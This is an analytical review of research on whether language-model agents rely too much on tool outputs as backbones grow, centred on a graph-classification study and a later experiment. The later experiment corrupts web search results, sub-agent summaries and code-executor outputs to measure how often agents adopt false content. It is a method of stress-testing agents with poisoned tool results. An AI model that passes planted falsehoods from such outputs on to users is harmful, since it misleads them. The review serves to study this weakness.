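# How language-model agents' deference to tool outputs changes with model scale

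## When is it a mistake for an agent to trust its tools?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, its *backbone*, in a loop and lets the model call tools, such as web search, a calculator, a trained classifier or another language model. A *tool output* is the result a tool returns, which the agent reads as text before it answers or acts again. Tools make mistakes. Search engines return outdated pages, classifiers mislabel unusual cases and programs contain bugs. An agent *defers* when it takes a tool output as its answer. Deferring can be right or wrong, and developers often leave the agent to judge which. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) describe this as assuming a "discerning" caller, one that uses a tool when the tool deserves trust and turns to other evidence when it does not.

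### Calling a tool and believing it

Several experiments on deference use the loop from *ReAct*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Reasoning only adds to the text on which the next step depends, while an action interacts with something outside the program and returns an observation. For factual questions, Yao and colleagues allowed three actions on Wikipedia: *search* returns the opening sentences of a page, *lookup* finds the next sentence containing a given string, and *finish* submits an answer.

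Suppose an agent is asked which animal first orbited the Earth. It decides to check the record of early spaceflight and calls search[first animal to orbit the Earth]. The search returns a passage naming Laika, a Soviet dog, and the agent answers with finish[Laika]. If the passage instead names Albert II, a monkey that went into space earlier but did not enter orbit, the agent follows the same steps, and nothing in them marks the passage as false. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put this question to 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. All of them named Laika without a tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading search results that the researchers had altered.

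The agent in this trace decides whether to call a tool and later decides what to do with the output. The first decision has its own literature. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) summarises one criterion, that an agent should call a tool only when its own reasoning cannot settle the question. By this criterion, an agent can fail by answering directly when it lacks the evidence or by making queries it does not need. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) instead distinguishes a model that does not recognise a situation that warrants action from one that recognises it but is still too reluctant or too ready to act.

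Deference concerns whether an agent believes a tool's output, not whether it calls the tool. An agent can have good reason to search and still have good reason to doubt what it finds, so experimenters try to separate the two decisions. Wang and Vemuri instruct their agent to consult its tools before answering, so a call shows only that the agent followed the prompt, and the informative behaviour is what it does afterward. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) fixes the question and the call in advance and varies only what the tool returns.

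### The rule for good deference

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection with an AI adviser, contains the simplest version of the rule. A person compares their own chance of being right with the accuracy they expect of the adviser, goes with whichever is higher, and is indifferent if the two are equal. Applied to agents, the rule is that an agent should follow a tool when, given the evidence at hand, the tool's output is more likely to be right than the agent's own answer. That evidence includes the fact that the two disagree, and may also include the tool's past record, how confident the agent is in its answer, and whether the output fits with everything else the agent has read.

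This rule judges the decision rather than its outcome. Much of the research on people who take advice from AI judges the outcome. In the definitions that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) collects, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. By that standard, a navigator who follows an instrument that is right 99 times in 100 has over-relied whenever the instrument is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the definition also leads to contradictions. Human–AI teams often score below the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet when researchers count cases, they find most of the loss where people accepted wrong advice, which the definition labels as following too much. Guo and colleagues propose comparing the decision-maker with a rational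 one who sees the same information. They then separate the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

To see why the agent's strength matters, suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the agent's. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, fails only when both are wrong.

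| | Agent right 50% of the time alone | Agent right 90% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 80% | 80% |
| Never follows the tool | 50% | 90% |
| Perfect selector | 90% | 98% |
| Questions where only the tool is right | 40% | 8% |
| Questions where only the agent is right | 10% | 18% |

An agent that always follows its tool scores 80% in both columns, but its gap to the perfect selector grows from 10 points to 18. The gap grows because the agent more often discards its own answer when that answer is better than the tool's.

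The rule also leads to different decisions in the two columns. When an agent and its tool disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The tool is right in 40 of every 50 disagreements (80%) with the weaker agent, but in 8 of every 26 (about 31%) with the stronger one. Without other evidence, the weaker agent should therefore always accept the tool's answer when they disagree, while the stronger agent should always keep its own.

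No real agent is a perfect selector. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if an adviser's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow whichever source is better on average. That policy scores 80% in the first column and 90% in the second. The stronger agent could therefore recover 10 of its 18 lost points with only a correct view of the tool's overall reliability. Recovering the other 8, or any of the weaker agent's 10, requires some sign that a particular output is wrong.

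The rule also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that the agent must choose at once, when often it can check first at some cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) therefore defines good reliance as taking the action with the lowest expected total cost given the evidence so far, accounting for what the agent would learn for later steps. In one of the paper's scenarios, testing a doubtful source costs 0.30 and lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046, so the agent should skip the test even though it would be informative.

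### What the common measures can and cannot show

Wang and Vemuri use the *agreement rate*, the share of questions on which the agent's final answer equals the tool's. It is easy to collect and needs no corrupted outputs (outputs that experimenters have deliberately made wrong). But two accurate sources often agree without either following the other. If both agents in the example had no access to the tool, the weaker one would still match it on at least 40% of questions and the stronger one on at least 72%, because the agent and the tool are both right on those questions. Agreement can therefore rise with model quality without any deference. Wang and Vemuri guard against this by also running the agent without the tool and checking how much its answers change. Schemmer and colleagues, who study people, record each person's answer before the advice arrives and exclude cases where the advice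 merely confirms it.

Corrupted tool outputs give a sharper test. Yang and colleagues define the *adoption rate* as the share of cases in which injected content appears in the final answer, counting only cases where the agent saw it. They need this restriction because an agent that searches elsewhere may never see the false value. A high adoption rate shows that wrong outputs reach the user. Yang and colleagues stress that it does not by itself establish over-reliance, because tools exist to supply what the model lacks, and an agent with no answer of its own may have no better option than to believe the search page. The rate also depends on how plausible the false value is. For a question about the German chancellor, the researchers tried both the number 11 and Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

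The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool; Yang and colleagues require at least two correct answers in three tries. This comes much closer to measuring over-reliance, because the model has shown that it can give a better answer on its own. Some overrides may still be reasonable. A model that is right two times in three may be unsure of the answer, and on a fact that changes from month to month, it can be sensible to accept a search result even when the model's memory happens to be current. Override rates are also hard to compare across model sizes, because a larger model answers more questions correctly unaided, including some that it only just manages, so the rates for a small and a large model cover different sets of questions. Varlamov and colleagues meet the same problem when they retrain a model, and compare the versions before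 and after only on questions that fall into the same category for both.

*Retention* is how often a model keeps its own correct answer when the tool output is wrong, so a model that ignores every tool scores 100%. Retention is not exactly 100% minus the override rate, because a model may also abstain or give a third answer. Varlamov and colleagues require a best guess in the round without tools, even from models that would otherwise decline, and they regard the resulting retention as an upper bound for ordinary use.

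Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, define an agent's *fallback* as what it achieves with no information from the tool. They measure it by running the same loop with the same prompt and available actions, but withholding the task evidence. Comparing clean with corrupted outputs shows only that corruption takes away some of a tool's benefit, while comparing corrupted outputs with the fallback shows whether the agent would have done better with nothing. If a tool is wrong every time, an agent that always follows it scores zero and loses its entire fallback, so the better the agent was alone, the more it loses. The measure does not show whether the agent noticed a problem.

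The last of the common measures is the *oracle gap*, the accuracy an agent loses against an ideal selector that picks the best available answer for each question. Wang and Vemuri use it to measure how much accuracy an agent loses by deferring to its tools. The gap can never be negative, because the selector may also pick the agent's actual answer, so only its size is informative. But it makes the alternatives to deference look better than they are. In the first column of the table, the selector would still reach 90% if the agent answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, because the selector would use the guesses that happened to be right. A large oracle gap shows that right answers were available, but not that anyone could have identified them without the answer key.

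### Measuring discernment

None of these figures, taken alone, separates an agent that follows selectively from one that is merely trusting or merely stubborn. Two rates together do. Let *H* be the rate at which an agent follows a correct tool when its own answer is wrong, and *F* the rate at which it follows a wrong tool when its own answer is right. A simple measure of discernment is then

*D* = *H* − *F*.

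An agent that always follows its tools has *H* = *F* = 1 and scores 0. An agent that never follows them also scores 0, and one that judges perfectly when to follow them scores 1.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, after signal-detection theory, the study of how observers tell signals from noise. They also show how the two rates turn into accuracy. If the agent alone is right with probability *a* and the tool with probability *t*, if errors are independent, and if nobody changes an answer that the other source confirms, then

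accuracy = *at* + *a*(1 − *t*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*tH*.

The first term covers questions that the agent and the tool both get right. The second covers questions where the agent correctly resists the tool, and the third covers questions where it correctly defers. Setting *H* and *F* to 1 gives the tool's own accuracy, as expected.

The formula also shows that *D* alone does not determine whether a tool helps. A moderately discerning agent can still lose accuracy by listening to a tool if it is accurate enough on its own and the tool is not. Suppose both agents in the example have *H* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.5, so that *D* is 0.4 for each. The weaker agent reaches 81%, slightly better than it would by always following the tool. The stronger one reaches 88.2%, which is worse than the 90% it would score by ignoring the tool.

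Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people shows why both rates are needed. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw a classifier's verdict and could then revise their answers. In the group that received no explanations, people kept a correct answer against wrong advice about 72% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But the same people accepted correct advice against their own wrong answer only about 30% of the time. With *F* at 28% and *H* at 30%, *D* is about 0.01. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong.

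Studies of language models use the same pair of rates under other names. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "selective" if it keeps at least half of its right answers against wrong assertions and accepts at least half of the right assertions that contradict its wrong answers. A model that accepts the right assertions but keeps fewer than half of its own right answers is "impressionable". The thresholds are generous, since a model exactly at both would count as selective with a *D* of 0. Varlamov and colleagues require a remedy to raise retention with no detectable fall in correct-tool following, which rules out a model that has only learned to distrust everything.

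*D* also has a technical weakness because it depends partly on an agent's general tendency to accept or reject advice. Berger and colleagues separate this tendency from the ability to tell good advice from bad. For the same ability, an agent gets a smaller *D* when it accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing. This is tolerable for most comparisons as long as *H* and *F* are also reported.

### Scale, capability and the case for better judgement

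*Scale* here means the size of the backbone, counted in parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. *Capability* means what the model can do, which also depends on its training and on how much reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers do not always distinguish the two; Wang and Vemuri, for example, describe a comparison of four model sizes as a sweep of capability. But a smaller model can score much higher than a larger one. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test without tools, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and its reasoning mode switched on scored 87.6%, while a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and no such mode scored 68.8%. Li and colleagues found that letting the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason first raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 50% to 95%.

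The best argument that judgement improves with model strength starts from the fact that a stronger model more often has the right answer already, so a wrong tool output more often conflicts with something it knows. It should also be better at telling which of its answers are reliable. And it can check the output itself, by redoing the sum, searching again or noticing that the output is the wrong kind of answer, such as a number when the question asks for a chancellor. These advantages should lower *F*, and they give no reason to expect *H* to fall.

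There is solid evidence that larger models know more. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with size in every model family tested. It is less certain whether models rely on that knowledge over outside claims. Li and colleagues estimated how much models' answers depended on their own knowledge rather than on assertions from users and documents. The models' own knowledge had an average share of 77% in the GPT-4o family and 38% in the Llama family. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on their own knowledge. However, that comparison is between models from different makers. Among the untuned Llama 3 models, the larger one relied less on its own knowledge for commonsense questions (38%, against 52% for the smaller one).

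Self-knowledge is the weaker part of the argument. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites early support for it from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that the probabilities larger models give to their answers are reasonably well calibrated when the options come in the right format, so that answers given 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. But calibration can improve without a model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, models' typical stated confidence lay between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), which covers four open-weight models and one frontier model, finds no systematic link between size and the ability to tell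 right answers from wrong ones.

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) studied models that revise an answer after being told that their peers disagree. A revision does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so to block only the harmful revisions, a model would have to distinguish its right first answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured this ability with a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.78 at 7 billion and still only 0.81 at 72 billion on one question set, with 0.67 on another. This limit may not fully apply to tools, because Hu's models were told only how many peers disagreed and how confident they were, while a tool output often contains material that an agent can test.

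The best recent evidence for the optimistic case comes from testing. Chu and Huang gave seven models 324 scenarios about when to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. A current model can therefore decide almost perfectly when to rely on a partner, at least when the prompt states how the partner behaves and what each action costs. A search engine never provides this information. Six of the seven models repeatedly paid for tests they did not need, so the weaker models were not uniformly checking too little. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have improved any later decision even if they had been free.

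If the assumption is right, *F* should fall as backbones grow, while *H* stays high. If both fell, that would mean only that larger models trust their tools less. Wang and Vemuri tested the premise of the discerning caller and found that agreement with the tool rose with model size.

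## What did the study that found deference rising with size show?

Wang and Vemuri published *When the Tool Decides* in June 2026. Their agent sorts scientific papers by subject, and its main tool is a small neural network they trained for that task. Other researchers had begun giving agents such networks and assuming that the agents would judge when to trust the outputs.

### The task and the tool

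The papers come from ogbn-arxiv, a standard data set containing a network of 169,343 computer-science papers linked by citations. The task is to assign a paper to one of 40 subject areas. A *graph neural network* repeatedly combines a paper's features with those of the papers linked to it, so after two rounds the prediction also draws on papers two citations away. Using the links improves accuracy considerably. In *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which introduced the data set, a simple model using only averaged word features classified 55.5% of the test papers correctly, while a standard graph convolutional network, the type Wang and Vemuri use, reached 71.7%.

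*Local homophily* is the share of a paper's neighbours in the network that have the same subject as it does. If eight of a machine-learning paper's ten neighbours are also about machine learning, its local homophily is 0.8. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data set as a whole is fairly homophilous, at about 66%. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives theoretical grounds to expect that a graph neural network trained on such data will do worse on a paper whose neighbours mostly belong to other fields. The tool therefore has weak spots that an agent might learn to recognise, but the agent cannot look up a paper's homophily because the figure depends on the label it is trying to predict.

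Wang and Vemuri trained a two-layer network on the official training papers and then froze it, so every language model called the same network. They repeated the main comparisons with five seeds, each with a newly trained network and a new sample of papers.

### Four ways to classify a paper

The experiment compares four set-ups, or arms.

| Arm | What it had to go on |
|---|---|
| Agent with the network as a tool | The paper's text, plus the network's prediction with a confidence value, an anomaly score and a tool for estimating whether two papers are linked |
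| Agent with neighbour lookup | The paper's text, plus up to ten neighbours, with the subject of each one that was in the training set, and the number of links |
| Network alone | The network's prediction, with no language model |
| Model alone | The paper's text |

The paper's text was its title and abstract, cut to 500 characters. In every arm with a language model, the prompt also gave a numbered list of candidate subjects, and the model had to reply with one of the numbers. The neighbour lookup showed an agent the subjects of neighbouring papers but none of their text. Wang and Vemuri gave the language-model arms the same budget of 5,000 tokens and six tool calls per paper, so that none could win by using more tokens or calls. The agents had at most four steps, after which the program prompted them for a final answer.

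The first arm measures deference by whether the agent adopts the prediction, since its prompt told the agent to consult the tools first. The design also made it easy to defer. The prediction tool returned a class number and a confidence value, and the required answer was also a class number, so an agent could finish the task by calling the tool once and copying the number. To disagree, it had to match an abstract against 40 labels.

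Checking the tool also took little effort, at least in principle. According to the prompt, a higher anomaly score meant the network was more likely to be wrong about this paper. The link tool was much less useful because it required the identifier of a neighbouring paper, which neither the published task prompt nor the other two tools in this arm supplied.

The agents ran on four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a family of open-weight models that Alibaba released in 2024.

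### Agreement and the oracle gap

| Backbone | Agreement with the network | Oracle gap across homophily levels | Oracle gap at high homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.60 | | |
| 3 billion | 0.97 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.12 to 0.22 | 0.22 |

Among the models that could use the tool, agreement rose with size from 0.60 to 0.98. In 83% of its queries, the 7-billion-parameter agent, which Wang and Vemuri call a "parrot" of the network, made only one call and did not read the anomaly score. The smallest model barely called the tool, so its agreement doesn't measure deference, and Wang and Vemuri ran it with only one seed.

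Agreement this high leaves little room for the agent to have contributed. If its answer matches the network's on 98 of every 100 papers, its accuracy must be within two points of the network's. High agreement also limits discernment, the measure *D* = *H* − *F* from the previous section. Suppose that on 10 of every 100 papers, the model alone would have been right and the network wrong. Even if both of the agent's departures fell among those ten, it would still have followed the network on the other eight. *F*, the rate at which it follows a wrong tool against its own right answer, would then be at least 0.8, and *D* at most 0.2.

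At high homophily, the accuracy lost compared with an ideal selector (the oracle gap) nearly doubled between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The network was frozen and both agents copied it, so their accuracy hardly changed, while the alternatives improved. With the largest backbone, the agent that looked up neighbours' subjects was right on 81% of high-homophily papers, against 71% for the network. Wang and Vemuri conclude that a stronger agent loses at least as much accuracy by deferring as a weaker one does, and more where better alternatives have emerged.

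They repeated the experiment on WikiCS, a set of Wikipedia articles about computer science joined by hyperlinks. The agent again adopted nearly all of the tool's predictions, and the selector again did better, by about 12 points. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of citation data, although both experiments used the same tool and model family.

### How much of the gap could a filter recover?

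If an agent defers too readily, a developer might add a *gate*, a rule that decides for each paper whether to use the network or something else. Wang and Vemuri tried a simple gate based on one hand-picked feature and a small trained router. The simple gate raised accuracy on high-homophily papers from 71% to 83%, recovering about half of the gap. It did not raise accuracy over all papers, so it must have lowered accuracy on the others. The likely reason is that neighbours' subjects are a good guide in a uniform neighbourhood but not in a mixed one, and a gate cannot identify the kind of neighbourhood with certainty.

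Wang and Vemuri then estimated the most that any gate could achieve with four standard features available at the time of the prediction. A gate that uses only those features has to treat papers with the same values alike. One of their estimators therefore groups papers with similar values and finds the best choice for each group, while the other uses the papers most similar to each individual paper. They scored the choices on held-out papers so that choices that had worked by luck would not inflate the estimates. As a control, they shuffled the features to measure how much a gate would seem to gain from noise.

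On ogbn-arxiv, the best achievable gate recovered at most a third of the gap, which averaged somewhere between 12 and 22 points, so the most it could recover was 4 to 7 points. On WikiCS, it recovered 1.4 to 1.7 points out of 11.9, only slightly more than with shuffled features. Wang and Vemuri infer that information is the bottleneck and that a cleverer router would not help much.

Work on the reverse problem gives similar numbers. In *Glance for Context*, Loveland, Yang and Koutra (2025) let a graph neural network predict first and then decided which papers to pass to a language model. They scored each routing rule by the number of predictions it corrected minus the number it spoiled, divided by the number it passed on. On a newer citation data set, passing on the 10% to 20% of papers a basic network was least certain about scored 0.13 to 0.15, a gain of about 1.5 to 2.6 points over the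 whole data set. On another data set, the same rule spoiled more predictions than it corrected. Their trained router raised overall accuracy by at most 0.9%, though it gained up to 13% on papers with low homophily.

But the ceiling applies only to gates that use those four features. An agent also has the title and abstract, and it could notice that a predicted subject does not fit the text. A better reader might therefore recover more than Wang and Vemuri's estimate, which is much stronger evidence about the limits of simple filters than about those of discerning agents.

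### Does the rise in agreement mean worse judgement?

Nearly all of the rise took place between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, followed by a plateau, and the trend comes from one model family. Wang and Vemuri say that the step from 0.97 to 0.98 is within noise and that their claim rests on the contrast between the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the larger ones.

The 1.5-billion-parameter agent departed from the network's prediction on 40% of papers. It discarded right predictions more often than it corrected wrong ones, which lowered its accuracy, so the departures did not reflect better judgement. A small model can also fail in an agent loop for reasons unrelated to trust. In *A Comprehensive Analysis on LLM-based Node Classification Algorithms*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify WikiCS articles. Its accuracy fell from 57% with a direct question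 to 22% with a ReAct-style prompt. They attribute such drops to overlong and badly formatted answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 69% with both prompts.

When a reply lacked the required answer line, Wang and Vemuri's program took the last number in the text that could be a subject, or recorded class 0 if it found none. They report that the class-0 rule affected only the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Mistral, a model from another family. Even so, an agreement rate counts every garbled answer as a departure from the tool, so part of the rise in agreement from 0.60 to 0.97 may reflect larger models being better at reading a number and repeating it.

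Agreement also combines good and bad deference, because it rises with both *H*, the rate at which the agent accepts right corrections, and *F*. The move from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters probably raised both, but the accuracy figures suggest that the rise in *H* helped more than the rise in *F* hurt, so the added deference over this range was mostly an improvement.

### Was following the network a bad bet?

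On average, the network's predictions were better than the answers Wang and Vemuri's models gave without it. By the rule from the previous section, copying a prediction was therefore the better policy unless something showed that it was wrong.

Results from another paper show how much this depends on the backbone. *GraphDecisionBench* (Yang, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gave models the text of papers from ogbn-arxiv and some labelled examples, but no trained classifier to consult. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters was right 32% of the time, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters 51%, and GPT-6 Astra 73%. Wang and Vemuri's network scored 49% on one of their samples, while a standard network scores about 72% on the full test set, though these two figures are not directly comparable because the sample was stratified. If a model's errors are independent of the network's, we can use their accuracies to calculate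 how often the network is right when exactly one of the two is right.

| Model alone | Accuracy alone | If the network is right 49% of the time | If the network is right 72% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 32% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51% | 48% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 26% | 49% |

These are rough numbers from mismatched samples, but they suggest that deferring helped Wang and Vemuri's backbones, none of which was larger than 7 billion parameters. Copying 98% of the network's predictions would be a much clearer mistake for an agent that could classify papers from their abstracts about as well as the network does. Finkelshtein and colleagues found a model at about that level in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini classified 68.1% of their ogbn-arxiv sample correctly from text alone, matching a classical method that spreads known labels along the citation links.

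Copying the network was the better bet, but the 7-billion-parameter agent doesn't get full credit for it, because the published prompt didn't include the network's accuracy and the agent had no other way of knowing it. The agent also ignored the score, a warning signal that was described in the prompt and that it could have read with one more call. This is better evidence of indiscriminate trust than the agreement rate, even if reading the score would have changed few answers.

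### The alternatives the agent did not have

The paper compares the neighbour lookup, at 81%, with the network, at 71%, and describes an agent that "still defers" to the network. According to the appendix, only the other agent had the neighbour lookup. The agent with the network had three tools, all attached to the network, and could not list a paper's neighbours or see their subjects, so the comparison does not show an agent with both tools choosing the worse one.

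The deferring agent therefore could not have gained those ten points, however good its judgement. Its only real alternative was its own reading of the abstract, which was worse than the network on average. Since the ideal selector also uses the neighbour lookup, part of the oracle gap comes from information the deferring agent lacked. Testing whether stronger agents pass over better options would require giving one agent both tools and seeing which it follows when they disagree.

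The network may also have been weaker than necessary. Loveland and colleagues found that graph neural networks do best at high homophily, yet Wang and Vemuri's network scored 71% there, about the same as a standard network scores on the whole test set. The samples differ, so this is only a suspicion. If it is right, a better-trained network would have narrowed the neighbour lookup's lead and shrunk the gap.

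Luck also widens the gap, as it did for the coin-tossing agent in the previous section, and the effect grows with the number of sources. Suppose the network and one alternative each guess independently between two subjects on 40 of every 100 papers. On average, the selector gets 30 of the 40 right, while the network gets 20. With a third source of the same kind, the selector gets 35. Wang and Vemuri's models also chose their words partly at random, and the seeds did not fix that randomness. Two runs of the same arm could therefore disagree, and a selector would be more accurate even when choosing between those runs.

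The held-out gates avoid this problem, since a lucky answer on one paper does not help to predict the next. Their 4 to 7 points are therefore a fairer estimate of what a simple rule could have saved than the 12 to 22 points of the oracle gap. Both agents copied the network almost without exception, so the growth of the gap between 3 and 7 billion parameters does not mean that the larger agent behaved worse. The gap grew because copying loses more when the answers it replaces are better, as in the worked example of the previous section.

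### A comparison with inherited notes

No independent replication appears to have been published. The closest comparison is *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), which tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the experiment, an agent takes over a subtask from another agent and inherits that agent's notes, some of which are out of date. The tasks involve counting or adding up items, and the prompt always contains the data needed to work out the answer.

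When the prompt held a correct current note and eight copies of an outdated one, the two smaller models followed the outdated note in 44% and 38% of cases, and the two larger ones in 2% and 1%. The optimistic view predicts this decline with size. When Hu and Ramachandran then removed the current note, the four models followed the outdated one in 69%, 97%, 90% and 94% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 33 to 78 points.

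The second set of figures looks much like Wang and Vemuri's, with a jump at the bottom of the size range and a plateau above it. In both cases, the agent reads a single ready-made conclusion and can check it only against work it would have to do itself. Greater size seems to have helped Hu and Ramachandran's models choose between two stated conclusions, but not question a conclusion presented alone.

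Hu and Ramachandran tested deference to inherited notes rather than to tool outputs. Their result is the more worrying of the two because the outdated notes were always wrong, whereas the network in Wang and Vemuri's experiment was often the best guess available. Hu and Ramachandran's 8-billion-parameter model solved 85% of the tasks from the data alone, so most of its deference to a lone outdated note was over-reliance in the strict sense, since it could have found a better answer itself. This supports Wang and Vemuri's warning better than their own experiment does.

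Hu and Ramachandran's results are also a reason not to read much into a trend over three sizes. With the current note and 32 copies of the outdated one, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did 19 points worse than with no notes. The smallest model did about equally well with or without the notes, because the correct note helped it about as much as the outdated ones hurt it, and the larger models did better with the notes. Someone who had tested only the two smallest models would have concluded that inherited notes do more harm as models grow.

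### Other model families

Wang and Vemuri looked for the same behaviour in two other models of about 7 billion parameters. With the original Chinese prompts, Mistral-7B made only 0.39 tool calls per paper and agreed with the network 20% of the time, a figure that mostly reflects how rarely it used the tool. They therefore wrote a matching English prompt and ran Mistral, OLMo-2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and Qwen on the same network and 60 papers, with three seeds. With this prompt, Mistral made 1.27 calls per paper and OLMo made 1.39. Qwen agreed with the network 98% of the time, as it had in Chinese, while OLMo agreed 60% of the time and Mistral 53%.

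Agreement differed by 45 points between the Qwen and Mistral agents of about the same size, and by 38 points between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen agents. Whatever separates the two families, such as their training data or how their developers taught them to use tools, affected agreement at least as much as a more than fourfold increase in parameters did.

Mistral and OLMo deferred less but showed no better judgment about when to defer. Their accuracy was 32% and 36%, against 49% for the network they were consulting, so both would have done better by always copying its predictions. For every 100 papers, Mistral departed from the network's prediction on 47 and got 17 fewer right overall than the network did. At most 15 of those 47 departures can therefore have been correct, and in at least 17 of them Mistral discarded a right prediction. For OLMo, at most 13 or 14 of 40 departures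 can have been correct.

Wang and Vemuri describe this as a boundary condition. They expect the direction of the effect, but not its extreme size, to carry over to other families, and they restrict the strong claim to Qwen. The direction is less certain than this suggests, because they did not vary the size of the Mistral or OLMo models and so could measure a trend only in Qwen. They list other limits: two data sets, one kind of tool, no backbone above 7 billion parameters because they had a single graphics processor, and no test on networks where most links join different subjects and the tool would be weak throughout. They also leave open why agreement rises, though they mention that the tool's output may come to dominate the text the agent reads.

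In *When the Tool Decides*, the Qwen2.5 agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave the network's answer in about 97 to 98% of cases. This refutes the idea that a model that can use a tool will, without further design, also weigh the tool's output. The paper goes too far in concluding that stronger agents pass over better alternatives that their own strength created, because the deferring agent's tools did not include the alternative with the clearest advantage. The experiment covers the sizes at which models learn to use a tool at all, but stops before those at which they might have good reason to overrule one.

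## Do larger and newer models still adopt wrong tool outputs?

Wang and Vemuri's largest backbone had 7 billion parameters. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a much broader experiment with 14 models. The sizes given in model names range from 12 billion to 235 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model three tools in turn, corrupted the outputs and counted how often the false content reached the final answer.

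### Three tools that stay wrong

Yang and colleagues tested web search agents on 418 factual questions from FreshQA, which sorts questions by how quickly their answers change. Of these, 147 have answers that never change, 127 have answers that change slowly and 144 have answers that change fast. The agent writes its own queries and gets up to five results for each, but another language model first rewrites the results to support a false answer chosen in advance. A *plausible* false answer was once correct or is easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former chancellor. A *misplaced* one is the right answer to a different question. An *invented* one is a made-up name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an absurd number, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971.

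The researchers present the *sub-agent* to the agent as a second language model that reads a document and reports back, but they have prepared its summaries beforehand. The agent has to summarise three documents and can request a five-sentence summary of each from the sub-agent. The 45 documents are 15 well-known papers, 15 nineteenth-century novels and 15 papers published after every model's knowledge cutoff. In the plausible condition, the researchers replace one of the summary's main claims with a false one. For example, they change the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, to describe the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. In the other condition, they keep the true claims and add a false one.

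The *code executor* runs Python programs that the agent writes. Each of 300 problems is a single operation, such as a division or a logarithm, with the answer required to three decimal places. After the program runs, the experimenters' software multiplies every number in the program's output by a fixed factor. In the plausible condition, this makes the result 1% to 100% too large, or too small by the same ratio. In the harsher condition, the error is 101% to 10,000%. For half of the problems, the factor also reverses the sign.

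Consulting the same tool again does not help the agent. Further searches return results edited to support the same false answer, the sub-agent repeats its summary, and the executor applies the same factor every time. Searching again is normally one of the best ways to check a doubtful result, but here the agent can rely only on its own knowledge and arithmetic. The experiment therefore measures resistance to a tool that is consistently wrong rather than occasionally wrong.

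A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged whether the false content appeared in the search answers and summaries. Three people labelled 200 of the search answers, and the model agreed with their majority on 98.5%. It missed three of the 31 answers that adopted the false content and flagged no others by mistake, so the adoption rates reported for search may be slightly too low. Summaries were harder to judge, and the three people chose three different labels for 29 of 155. On the rest, the model agreed with the majority 94.4% of the time. A rule-based program graded the arithmetic. The researchers ran each condition of the main evaluation three times.

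### How often the false content got through

These percentages are averages over the 14 models. The override rates cover only questions the model answered correctly without the tool.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption, plausible corruption | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| Override, plausible corruption | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
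| Adoption, other corruption | 12.6 (misplaced), 36.9 (invented) | 27.3 (added claim) | 24.5 (larger error) |

Agents using web search gave up a right answer more than half the time. Some of this is defensible, since the search results all pointed to the same false answer and a model's memory may well be out of date. But the override rate was still about 54% for facts that never change, where a recent web page has no advantage over memory.

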